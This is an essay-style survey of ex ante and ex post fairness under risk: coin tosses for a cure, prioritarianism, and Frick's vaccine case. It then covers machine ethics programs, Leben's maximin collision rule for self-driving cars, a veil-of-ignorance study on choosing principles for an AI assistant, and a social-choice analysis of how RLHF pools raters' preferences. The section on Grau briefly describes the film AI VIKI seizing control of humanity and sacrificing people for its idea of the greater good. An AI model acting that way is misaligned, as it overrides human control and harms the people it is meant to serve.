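Health services rarely know which patients a treatment will help or how long they will live, so they often distribute chances of a benefit. We can judge a risky choice ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by the distributions of welfare that may result. A utilitarian gets the same answer either way, because the expected total of people's welfare equals the total of their expected welfare. People who care how welfare is distributed can get different answers from the two methods.

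### Tossing a coin for one cure

In 1967, Diamond objected to Harsanyi with a case in which two people have equal claims to a good that can't be divided. In a version that Parfit discusses, Jack and Jill will die at 40 unless cured, but we can cure only one, who will then live to 80. Curing Jack is exactly as good as curing Jill, but many people think tossing a coin is fairer than simply curing Jack, because the toss gives Jill a chance.

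Harsanyi's second premise, that the social ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, rules out this preference. One of those axioms is that mixing the same chance of a third option into two others doesn't change how they compare. Suppose we mix an even chance of curing Jack into each of our two options. The first becomes curing Jack for certain, and the second becomes the coin toss. Since the original options were equally good, the toss must be as good as curing Jack for certain. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals but thought that society also cares about how a choice is made. *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) counts the conflict between fair chances and fair outcomes among the serious drawbacks of Harsanyi's theorem.

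Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper that welfare economists do not have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", and that social choices should meet the same standards of consistency as individual ones. Someone who agrees can still recommend a coin toss to stop officials favouring their friends, but on this view the toss adds nothing when nobody is biased.

Parfit defends the toss against the view that only what actually happens matters. Jill would rather have a treatment with a 99 per cent chance of saving her than one with a 1 per cent chance, even though she might die either way, and she has a similar reason to want the toss. This explains what Jill wants, but Jack has an equally strong reason to want us to skip the toss and cure him. Parfit's better argument is that equal chances are worth something and, when there is time for a toss, giving them has no downside.

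Broome tried to justify the toss without giving up the axiom. On his account, fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength, and when we can satisfy only one of two equal claims, giving both people an equal chance partly makes up for this. If we cure Jack without a toss, Jill dies and also suffers an unfairness, so the outcome is different from one in which Jack wins a toss. Suppose the cure is worth 40 units and the unfairness lowers Jill's welfare by 2. Curing Jack without a toss is then worth 38 and the toss is worth 40, so even someone who only adds up welfare should toss the coin. Preferring the toss is consistent with the axiom because curing Jack without a toss no longer counts as one of the toss's possible results.

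The danger is that we could rescue the axioms from any counterexample by redescribing the outcomes. Broome would distinguish two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. But then we have to decide whether unfairness matters before we can apply the axiom, so we can't use the axiom to settle the dispute with Diamond.

Valuing equal chances might also give us a reason to toss the coin again after it has landed. If Jack wins, Jill's chance falls to zero, and another toss would make their chances equal again. *Assessing risky social situations* attributes this objection to Broome and the economists Roger Myerson and Peter Hammond. It also describes Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal's answer, which is to compare people's chances only at one relevant time and let later decisions depend on the past. On this view, Jill has already had her chance, so we needn't give her another.

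### When a gamble improves everyone's prospects

Tossing a coin for the cure doesn't change how many years Jack and Jill will have between them. The choice is harder when a gamble raises everyone's expected welfare but is certain to leave somebody badly off. According to the ex ante Pareto principle, we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects. *The Equality Objection* relied on this principle to argue that Abel and Beth should toss for 80 and 20 instead of accepting 45 each.

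Suppose a gamble gives Ann 100 and Bob 0, or Ann 0 and Bob 100, with equal chances. The alternative is a sure 45 each. Each person expects 50 from the gamble, so ex ante Pareto favours it. Prioritarians can apply the square root either to the outcomes or to the prospects:

| Rule | Gamble | Sure 45 each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | 100 | 90 | Gamble |
| Priority applied to outcomes | √100 + √0 = 10 | √45 + √45 ≈ 13.4 | Sure 45 each |
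| Priority applied to prospects | √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 | √45 + √45 ≈ 13.4 | Gamble |

Applying priority to outcomes means choosing the option that both people expect to be worse for them. Applying it to prospects avoids this, but doesn't account for the certainty that one of them will end up with nothing.

No prioritarian formula avoids the problem. Adler compares ex ante Pareto with Dominance, the principle that we should choose an option if all its possible results are better than all those of the alternative. A prioritarian who uses the square root thinks 45 each is better than 100 for either person and 0 for the other, so Dominance requires the sure option, while ex ante Pareto requires the gamble. Adler would give up ex ante Pareto. If we judge choices by their consequences, it is hard to justify choosing an option we know will turn out worse.

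Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, objects that giving priority to the worse off can favour acts that increase inequality, lower total welfare and worsen everyone's prospects. Suppose, to use our own numbers, that Ann and Bob will both be at 100 if a coin lands heads and both at 4 if it lands tails. We could instead give them 81 each on heads, and on tails 16 for Ann and 9 for Bob. Ann's expected welfare would fall from 52 to 48.5 and Bob's from 52 to 45, and they would be unequal on tails. But a prioritarian who values each person's welfare by its square root would favour the change, because the expected sum of the square roots rises from 12 to 12.5. Ord sees little to recommend such acts. In this example, though, the act insures both people against the worst result, and the inequality exists only because Ann gains more from the insurance than Bob.

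Another rule finds, for each possible distribution, the welfare level that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then averages these levels. With the square root, 100 and 0 is as good as 25 each, so the first gamble scores 25 and ranks below the sure 45. If Ann and Bob would both be at 100 or both at 0, the gamble scores 50 and ranks above it. The rule therefore satisfies ex ante Pareto whenever everyone would be equally well off in every outcome. Adler objects that its ranking of two policies can depend on how well off unaffected people are, including people who have already died.

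### One person's risk and two people's claims

Applying priority to outcomes makes us cautious even when only one person is involved. If Ann alone faced an even chance of 100 or 0, the gamble would score 5, while a guaranteed 45 would score about 6.7. We would therefore refuse the gamble on her behalf, even though it would give her higher expected welfare.

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) use such cases to argue against prioritarianism. They imagine a healthy young adult who will soon develop either a slight impairment, which makes it difficult to walk more than two kilometres, or a very severe one. We must choose a treatment before we know which impairment it will be, and each treatment works for only one of them.

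Suppose a person is equally likely to develop a slight or a severe impairment, and we can prepare to treat only one. Using our own numbers, suppose treatment would raise her welfare from 81 to 100 if the impairment is slight, or from 9 to 25 if it is severe. Preparing for the slight impairment gives her an expected gain of 9.5, and preparing for the severe one gives her 8. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think we may reasonably choose whichever gives her more expected welfare, if we consider her in isolation from other people. But if one person is certain to be severely impaired and another slightly, they think we should help the first, even though the gain is 16 instead of 19. This is because the second person's gain would not compensate the first for going untreated.

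Prioritarianism cannot reflect this shift. The square root rises by 2 between 9 and 25 and by 1 between 81 and 100, so treating the severe impairment counts for twice as much whether the two possibilities belong to one life or to two. In *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, Otsuka (2012) later distinguished the complaint that prioritarians give no weight to being able to tell a person that a risk was in her own interest from the complaint that they ignore whether people's claims compete.

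Parfit answers partly by defending caution. If the patient is unconscious and we don't know what she would want, he thinks it would be wrong to take some risks for her that she could reasonably take for herself. If she can choose, we should respect her choice, even if we think another treatment would make the outcome better. This makes the prioritarian answer less strange, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that expected welfare is what we should promote when we choose for a stranger and nobody else is involved.

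Parfit also argues that prioritarians can accept the shift if they give weight to people's prospects as well as to how they end up. In his example, Jill will live to 70, and Jack can have either a treatment that lets him live to 70 or a risky one that gives him an even chance of living to 90 or 60, for a life expectancy of 75. In a second case, taking the risk would give an even chance that Jill lives to 90 or that Jack lives only to 60, with the other person living to 70. Jill's life expectancy would then be 80 and Jack's 65. The total is 145 in both cases, but in the second more of the expected years go to the person with better prospects, so we have less reason to take the risk.

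This is a shift in the right direction, but it may be tiny. Suppose we add a score for outcomes to a score for prospects, using the square root for both. If Jack's possible loss is ten years, we reach different verdicts on the two cases only when the possible gain is about ten and a half years. With a possible gain of 20 years, as in Parfit's example, we should take the risk in both cases. Otsuka also questions whether prospects deserve any weight of their own once we can see how the outcomes will be distributed.

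Parfit also replies with a case that involves no inequality, comparing a hell in which 15 people each suffer a hundred years of agony with one in which a billion people each suffer for a minute. The second contains slightly more total suffering, but the first seems clearly worse. An egalitarian can't explain why, since everyone within each hell is equally badly off. A prioritarian can, and so can someone who thinks a minute of agony is too little to count against a century of it. The example therefore counts more against egalitarians than against people who compare competing claims.

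### Using what we already know

In Parfit's most difficult case for Otsuka and Voorhoeve, either Tom will be severely impaired and Ted slightly, or the reverse, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If we treat whoever has the slight impairment, we can tell each of them that this gave him the larger expected gain. Each faces the same gamble as the young adult. Yet Otsuka thinks we should treat whoever has the severe impairment, so Parfit asks why the same justification is good enough for one person but not for two.

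In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) consider choices where one option gives everyone slightly better prospects and the other makes the worst outcomes much less bad. They argue that in such cases we should do what we know we would choose if we had full information. Their opening example is the decision the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force faced in 2009 about mammograms for women in their forties. Screening catches some cancers earlier but also leads to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies.

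In Ann and Bob's gamble, a fully informed adviser would know how the coin will land. An adviser who gives extra weight to the worse off would recommend 45 each whether it lands heads or tails. We can work this out without knowing how it will land, so our ignorance is no reason to choose the gamble. Such an adviser would also treat the severe impairment, whichever of Tom and Ted has it. But we can't tell what the adviser would recommend for the young adult, because that depends on which impairment she will have. Otsuka therefore holds that we may rely on expected welfare only when we can't work out what a fully informed adviser would recommend.

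This seems a good answer to Parfit's question, but it won't persuade a utilitarian. An adviser who adds up welfare would recommend the gamble however the coin lands, because it gives a total of 100 instead of 90. The argument also doesn't support Diamond. An adviser who knows that Jack will win the toss sees no difference between tossing the coin and curing him outright, unless, as Broome thinks, going without a chance is itself bad for Jill.

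*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not fully defined, because people's prospects can depend on how we identify them. Ann and Bob each expect 50 from the gamble, but "the person who will lose the toss" can expect only 0. If it is enough for everyone to gain under at least one way of identifying them, the principle is equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. If everyone must gain under every way of identifying them, the principle doesn't favour the gamble, since the loser would be better off with 45.

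### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher Johann Frick argued in 2015 that contractualists should nevertheless judge policies by people's prospects. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will leave each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. If we compared the strongest complaints afterwards, a death would outweigh a paralysed leg, and we would have to choose the first vaccine.

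Frick thinks we should choose the second vaccine because it is the better bet for every child. If only one child were at risk, we would choose it for that child's sake, and nobody gets a new complaint when other children face the same choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could reply that we know that about a thousand children who could have lived will die. But a prioritarian might choose the second vaccine too. If a child's welfare is 1 if she dies, 81 with a paralysed leg and 100 in full health, and the prioritarian values welfare by its square root, the average value is about 9.99 with the second vaccine and 9 with the first. Frick's example therefore works best against people who compare complaints one at a time and never add them.

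Frick's view gives a different answer if we know which thousand children the second vaccine will fail. The vaccine then offers those children nothing, so they can reject its use, although no more children would die than before. A genetic test that identified them could therefore make the right policy wrong. Frick accepts that this knowledge matters, since we can no longer tell those children that the policy was in their interest. This is uncomfortable because officials who wanted to use the second vaccine would have a reason not to run the test.

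### A small risk spread over many people

Suppose a million people are all at 81. A policy would raise 999,000 of them by a tenth of a unit and reduce the other 1,000 to 1, which increases total welfare by 19,900. We might choose the 1,000 by lot, or know in advance who they will be. In a third version, everyone shares the same fate, with one chance in 1,000 that all million fall to 1 and 999 that they all gain. Each view then gives these answers, using the square root for priority:

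| View | Losers chosen by lot | Losers known in advance | Everyone shares the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Priority applied to prospects | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Frick's contractualism | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Priority applied to outcomes | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Averaging equally good levels | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument implies that someone who gives this much priority to the worse off should reject the policy in the first two versions. It doesn't settle the version where everyone shares the risk, because an informed adviser would probably recommend the policy but might not. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's distinction also makes the shared risk easier to accept, since nobody gains at anyone else's expense. Many ordinary hazards, such as road accidents and air pollution, are closer to the lottery, because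 in a large population somebody is almost certain to be harmed.

Adler prefers to apply priority to outcomes when governments regulate deadly risks, partly because officials then need to know only how a policy changes the risks of the people it affects. He tested the approach on a simulated population of five age groups at five income levels. The policies reduced the risk of death by an average of 1 in 100,000, and everyone paid the same amount. If everyone's risk fell equally, the policy was worth adopting at a cost of up to $50 per person on the total view and $94 under Atkinson's rule with the degree of priority set at 2. These limits were $72 and $223 if only the youngest group benefited, and $27 and $20 if only the oldest did. Priority makes a large difference for the youngest because people who die young have had less welfare over their whole lives.

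## Robots and programs designed to maximise welfare

Someone who programs a machine to choose between people has to settle on a rule for doing so in advance. In the early 2000s, researchers in the new field of machine ethics began writing moral theories into software, and several of them started with utilitarianism. In 2005, AAAI, an American association for artificial intelligence research, held a symposium that included a paper on the Utilibot, a mobile robot based on utilitarianism (AAAI, 2005).

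Utilitarianism suited these designers because it turns moral questions into arithmetic. In *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, Grau (2010) thinks this appeals to programmers and engineers, as do the theory's simplicity and its closeness to common sense. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* adds that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalize. Although that may be true of systems built on rights or duties, it is no reason to add up people's welfare rather than combine it another way, since a program that has a number for each person can add the square roots or find the lowest number as easily as it can add the numbers themselves.

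### Jeremy

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe an early working example, a program from 2004 named Jeremy after Bentham. For each possible action, the user lists everyone it would affect and estimates how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for them, from 2 for "very pleasurable" to −2 for "very displeasurable". The user also rates each effect as very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely, which count as probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and displays the action with the highest total. The full formula, which Jeremy simplifies, also includes how long the pleasure or displeasure lasts:

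total net pleasure = sum over all people of (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose two actions would each affect three people for one day:

| Person | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Bob | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Cara | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Jeremy recommends the first action, although Cara will very probably suffer badly and the second action would probably harm nobody. Her suffering cancels out Ann's pleasure in the sum, and the total would be the same if Ann suffered and Cara benefited. The short scale makes this worse for people with a lot to lose. If −2 is the lowest possible score, three people who are somewhat pleased outweigh one person in agony. A finer scale would correct that, but enough small pleasures would still outweigh the agony.

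Anderson and colleagues wanted an ethical theory that was consistent, complete and practical, and that agreed with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought a theory based on adding up pleasure could meet the first three requirements. A machine might follow it better than a person, since it could calculate exactly, favour nobody and consider every available action. But the theory failed the last requirement, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

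Anderson and colleagues turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, including keeping promises, treating people as they deserve, doing good and avoiding harm. Any of these can give way to a stronger duty, but Ross offered no method for deciding which is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues tried to derive one from examples. Their program MedEthEx advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scores both actions on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A learning algorithm produced a rule from four cases that ethicists had answered, and the rule also covered the other 14 possible cases.

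This approach deals with rights better than it deals with distribution. MedEthEx considers one patient at a time and leaves out justice, one of the four duties in the medical theory behind it. Anderson and colleagues also kept part of the utilitarian method. They consider intensity, duration and the number of people affected when scoring how far an action satisfies a duty, so many small benefits could still outweigh one large one within a single duty.

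### A robot with no projects of its own

Grau, who first published his argument in 2006, discusses the film *I, Robot*. In it, a central computer called VIKI tries to take control of humanity to save it from itself, and accepts that some people must be sacrificed. The film's hero, Del Spooner, distrusts robots because one once saved him, with a 45 per cent chance of survival, instead of a young girl with an 11 per cent chance. Spooner thinks a human would have known to try to save the girl.

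He might mean that the robot miscalculated, since the girl had more of her life ahead of her and perhaps more people who would miss her. For a utilitarian, trying to save her would be better only if her survival were worth more than about 4.1 times as much as his. If he could expect 40 more years and she could expect 70, trying to save him would gain 18 years on average, and trying to save her would gain 7.7. Other people's grief would have to make up the difference, and Grau considers this reading a stretch.

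Rival theories might well support saving Spooner too. Suppose he is 40, the girl is 10, and either would live to 80 if rescued. If we take the square root of each lifespan, her gain is about 5.8 and his is 2.6, but multiplying by their chances of survival reduces these to 0.64 and 1.18. Atkinson's family of rules gives the girl priority only if δ is above about 1.4. The scene is therefore weak evidence against utilitarianism in particular.

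Grau thinks Spooner is objecting to the calculation itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a similar objection with the case of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man has to remind himself that morality permits saving one's wife, Williams wrote, he has "one thought too many". Williams argued that utilitarianism alienates people from the commitments that make their lives their own. Susan Wolf similarly doubted that we should want to be moral saints, because morality would crowd out everything else in our lives.

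Grau finds this objection powerful against human utilitarians, but not against robot ones, because designers largely decide whether a robot has personal commitments. He suggests it may even be wrong to give a robot a self that needs a meaningful life and then require it to suppress that self for the general good. He grants that robots might develop in ways their designers did not predict.

This seems right about the robot, but robots often act on somebody's behalf. Later in the film, Spooner orders a robot called Sonny to save a woman Spooner cares about instead of helping him defeat VIKI. The order makes sense whether or not Sonny cares about her, because Spooner does. A robot that looks after a family may likewise need to respect the family's commitments, even if it has no commitments of its own.

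The other objection concerns the people a robot affects, so changing the robot's design doesn't remove it. Grau relies on Rawls's argument that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. A doctor who kills a healthy patient for organs that will save five others violates that patient's rights, and so would a robot that did the same. Grau concludes that we should not build robots that act as utilitarians towards humans.

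The argument is more convincing about VIKI and the organ harvester than about the robot that saved Spooner. That robot did not harm the girl to help him, and it could try to save only one of them. A ban on sacrificing people is not enough to decide how robots should distribute rescues or medicines.

Grau adds that utilitarian rules might be right for how robots treat one another, if they can feel but lack individual identity, like the film's interchangeable machines. He compares such robots to animals, which Nozick considered treating by utilitarian rules, though neither Nozick nor Grau thinks utilitarianism fully explains how even animals should be treated. Sonny, who questions the purpose of his own life, would deserve the protection we give people.

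Parfit's discussion of personal identity suggests a problem with this step. If a robot has little individual identity, its later pleasures may do less to make up for its earlier suffering. This is a reason to apply distributive principles to each moment of its existence instead of abandoning them. A rule that gave priority to relieving the worst suffering would suit such robots at least as well as one that maximized total welfare.

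### A car that protects whoever has the worst chance

*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) proposes an alternative to utilitarianism for self-driving cars that can't avoid a collision. The car would estimate each person's chance of survival under each action, then choose the action that a self-interested person would accept in Rawls's original position. Leben assumes that this person would follow maximin, so the car picks the action whose lowest chance of survival is highest. If actions tie, it compares their next-lowest chances, as leximin does.

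Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. The car can brake and hit them, or swerve into a wall:

| Action | Passenger's chance | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

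Leben's car brakes because 0.05 is higher than 0.01, even though braking kills nearly three more people on average than swerving would. It would still brake if there were a thousand pedestrians. Swapping the two numbers would make the car swerve, so a small error in its estimates could change who dies.

How the car breaks ties also matters. If the passenger's chance after swerving were also 0.05, leximin would compare the next-lowest chances, 0.05 for braking and 0.99 for swerving, and the car would swerve. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a slightly different step, in which the car removes the tied values and compares the rest. If the car removed every 0.05 at once, only chances of 0.99 would remain under either action, and it would choose at random, even though swerving would save far more people.

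Leben considers the objection that his rule rewards people for being poorly protected, since the person with the lowest chance of survival gets priority. He answers that such collisions are too rare to outweigh the ordinary benefits of taking precautions. He also responds to the complaint that the car lets too many people die. He replies that we might favour maximin if we didn't know who we would be, and that every rule has counterintuitive results if we follow it consistently. The second reply doesn't help us choose between rules, so his response to this complaint depends largely on the claim that we might favour maximin.

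In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) argues that we should reject Leben's proposal. He points out that survival is a primary good but a chance of survival may not be, so Leben's parties are choosing between gambles over a primary good. Keeling also relies on a principle much like the fourth axiom in Harsanyi's theorem, that any outcome can be outweighed if its probability is small enough. Maximin violates this principle because it ranks options only by their worst result, however unlikely.

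The point about gambles seems especially damaging. Leben gives his parties an equal chance of being each person involved, so someone behind the veil has about a 24 per cent chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79 per cent chance if it swerves. Caution makes no difference, because the only possible results are living and dying. Anyone who wants to live should prefer the car to swerve. Applying maximin to the results themselves wouldn't support braking either, since the worst result is death whether the car brakes or swerves.

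Rawls might also have objected that maximin is meant for a society's basic institutions. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that philosophers disagree about whether private companies are among them. *Towards Just AI Systems* adds that even if every AI system satisfies the difference principle on its own, society as a whole may not. In the collision, for example, the passenger has the lowest chance of survival but may be the richest person involved.

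Researchers at the Technical University of Munich later tried to spread risk fairly among road users (Hope, 2023, *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles*). One of them, Franziska Poszler, said in a statement on Presseportal that traditional ethical theories had led to a dead end because a car has to violate one principle or another in many traffic situations.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

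Leben assumed that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose maximin. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested what people chose in five online studies with 2,508 participants (2,101 after exclusions). Participants harvested trees in groups of four, each in their own field, and earned a larger bonus for every tree. Some fields had far more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible by helping in the richer fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some chose knowing which field they had, and others chose behind a veil.

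| Study | Participants | Version | Effect of the veil on the odds of helping the worst off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 times (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Other players openly bots | 4.5 times (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only A and B | No significant effect |

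If half the people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst off, an effect of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of those behind the veil did so. The two large studies, which give the most precise estimates, found much smaller effects than the first study.

Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst off, although collecting as many trees as possible would have given them a higher expected bonus. This is better evidence against Harsanyi's prediction than the experiment with sliders, where the equal split could also maximize expected earnings. But participants could choose between only two principles, and neither was the guaranteed floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred.

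Participants then got a new field and said which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now had a selfish reason to switch. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people with a selfish reason to give up maximizing, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the others kept it. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

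Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In study 1, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5 per cent for political views. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the most disadvantaged players is likely to call that fair.

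The wording may also have influenced participants. In study 4, the veil of ignorance made people more likely to help disadvantaged players even though they knew these were bots. In study 5, which left out the phrase "most disadvantaged", the effect was no longer significant, though the sample was small. Weidinger and colleagues conclude from this that people need principles put into words to reason about them morally. The phrase itself may instead have suggested the right answer.

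## How training on human feedback combines people's preferences

Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Developers of large language models usually skip that step. They ask many people to judge a model's answers, then train the model on all the judgements together. This determines how much each person's preferences count without anyone having to decide it openly.

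The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its main steps:

1. Developers start with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and from examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices from many raters.
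3. They fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that differences in score predict the raters' choices.
4. They adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability:

chance that a rater prefers *x* to *y* = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of *x* − score of *y*))

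When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 5 gives it a 99.3 per cent chance. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each answer gets a single score, and the fit ignores who made each choice, so it treats disagreement between two raters the same way as inconsistency by one rater.

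### What pooling does with disagreement

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer answer *x* to answer *y* by 1 unit, the other 30 per cent prefer *y* by 5 units, and everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. People in the majority then choose *x* 73.1 per cent of the time, and people in the minority choose it 0.7 per cent of the time:

share of labels favouring *x* = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 ≈ 51.4 per cent

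average gain from *x* over *y* = 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

The reward model scores *x* higher, although *y* is better by 0.8 units on average. Pooling the labels therefore already combines people's preferences, using a rule that differs from the utilitarian one.

*x* scores only about 0.055 higher than *y*, but the last step of training can magnify the effect of this lead. In the idealized case, training multiplies the odds of *x* over *y* by e^(0.055*k*), where *k* measures how strongly training favours high scores. If the two answers were equally likely at first, *x* would appear 63 per cent of the time with a *k* of 10, and 99.6 per cent with a *k* of 100.

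A stronger preference would not help the minority either. They already choose *y* 99.3 per cent of the time, so even if they preferred it by 500 units, the pooled share for *x* would fall only to 51.2 per cent. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the loss in average utility has no upper limit.

When there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them as the Borda count would, provided it has enough data and can give each answer any score. This voting rule, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, ranks each answer by its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. In the next example, half the raters love *x* and half dislike it:

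| Answer | Utility for half the raters | Utility for the other half | Average utility | Average chance of beating a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 8 | −4 | 2 | 50.6% |
| *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 61.4% |
| *z* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38.0% |

The reward model puts *y* first, although *x* has the higher average. Halpern and colleagues note that critics of the Borda count object to this tendency to favour bland options over divisive ones. Maximin would also choose *y*, because everyone has at least 1 with it. But the Borda count ranks *y* first because *y* often beats *z*, and if *z* were not among the answers, *x* would beat *y* with 50.3 per cent of the labels. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers the language model wrote. Near-copies of one answer can also change the ranking, which matters in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same reply.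 Adding up utilities avoids this problem because the totals for *x* and *y* don't depend on *z*.

Some developers replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win, which puts *x* first here. However, this method treats a majority of 50.3 per cent the same as a unanimous vote.

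A reward model can even go against a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. They build on a 2024 result that a simple reward model, fitted as well as possible, can give the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. A simple model can't fit every comparison, and the best overall fit may get a close comparison wrong, even when the voters agree on it, because other comparisons affect the fit more. They show that several more flexible kinds of reward model can still fail in this way, and they could rule out the failure for simple models only by assuming an idealized spread of comparisons. Harsanyi's theorem starts from respect for unanimous preferences, so going against them is a more basic departure from utilitarianism than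 giving people the wrong weights.

### What a rater's choice measures

"Utility" in these examples is the number that predicts a rater's choices, which can differ from welfare in two ways. First, the rater may not be the person the answer affects. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about stopping a medicine, and it can give either a short, confident answer or a longer one that includes a warning the patient needs. Raters who never take the medicine might prefer the short answer by 2 units because it reads better, even though the patient would be much better off with the long one. A method that perfectly satisfied the raters would then choose the worse answer for the patient, because the data doesn't include the patient's welfare.

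Second, the numbers measure how reliably someone chooses one answer over another. A tired rater who clicks almost at random will seem to have weak preferences, however much the answers matter to them, while a careful or opinionated rater will seem to have strong ones. Sen similarly complained that Harsanyi never connected lottery utilities to welfare. The link to welfare is probably weaker here than with lotteries, because attention and mood also affect how consistently people choose.

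High average utility among raters therefore amounts to high average welfare only if the raters are the people affected, know what is good for them, and choose more consistently when more is at stake, and to exactly the same degree. Research on RLHF mostly addresses the prior question of whether training satisfies the raters on average.

### How much average utility training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the shortfall as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a training method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β represents how closely choices follow those utilities.

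To put our first example on this scale, we divide its utilities by 5 and set β to 5. People in the majority then get 0.2 from *x* and nothing from *y*, and people in the minority get 1 from *y* and nothing from *x*. The average utility is 0.14 for *x* and 0.30 for *y*, so a model that always answers *x* falls short by a factor of about 2.1.

No method can avoid this kind of loss if each rater makes only one comparison. Imagine another population, in which every rater prefers *x* by 0.055 of the original units. They also choose *x* 51.4 per cent of the time, so their labels look exactly like those of the first population, although *x* is now the better answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that for every method there is some population with a distortion of at least

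(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. If the same people compared the same answers many times, we could tell the two populations apart, because some raters would choose *x* about 73 per cent of the time and others almost never. But standard RLHF discards this information by pooling the labels.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion in this setting. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, rather than fitting scores. When β is large, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high, even with no limit on how far training can move the model. If training has to keep the model close to the original, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently. Direct preference optimization,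 a popular variant that trains the language model without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF.

These results concern the worst possible populations, so we can't infer from them how much RLHF loses in practice. A method with a better guarantee also won't always produce a better result. In our first example, Nash learning also chooses *x*, because *x* wins the vote.

Aouad and colleagues explain the bias more directly. Under some assumptions about the data, RLHF recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the variance of their choices. Someone who chooses *x* with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). In our example, this is 0.197 for a person in the majority and 0.0066 for a person in the minority, so each person in the majority has about 30 times as much influence, even though people in the minority have more at stake.

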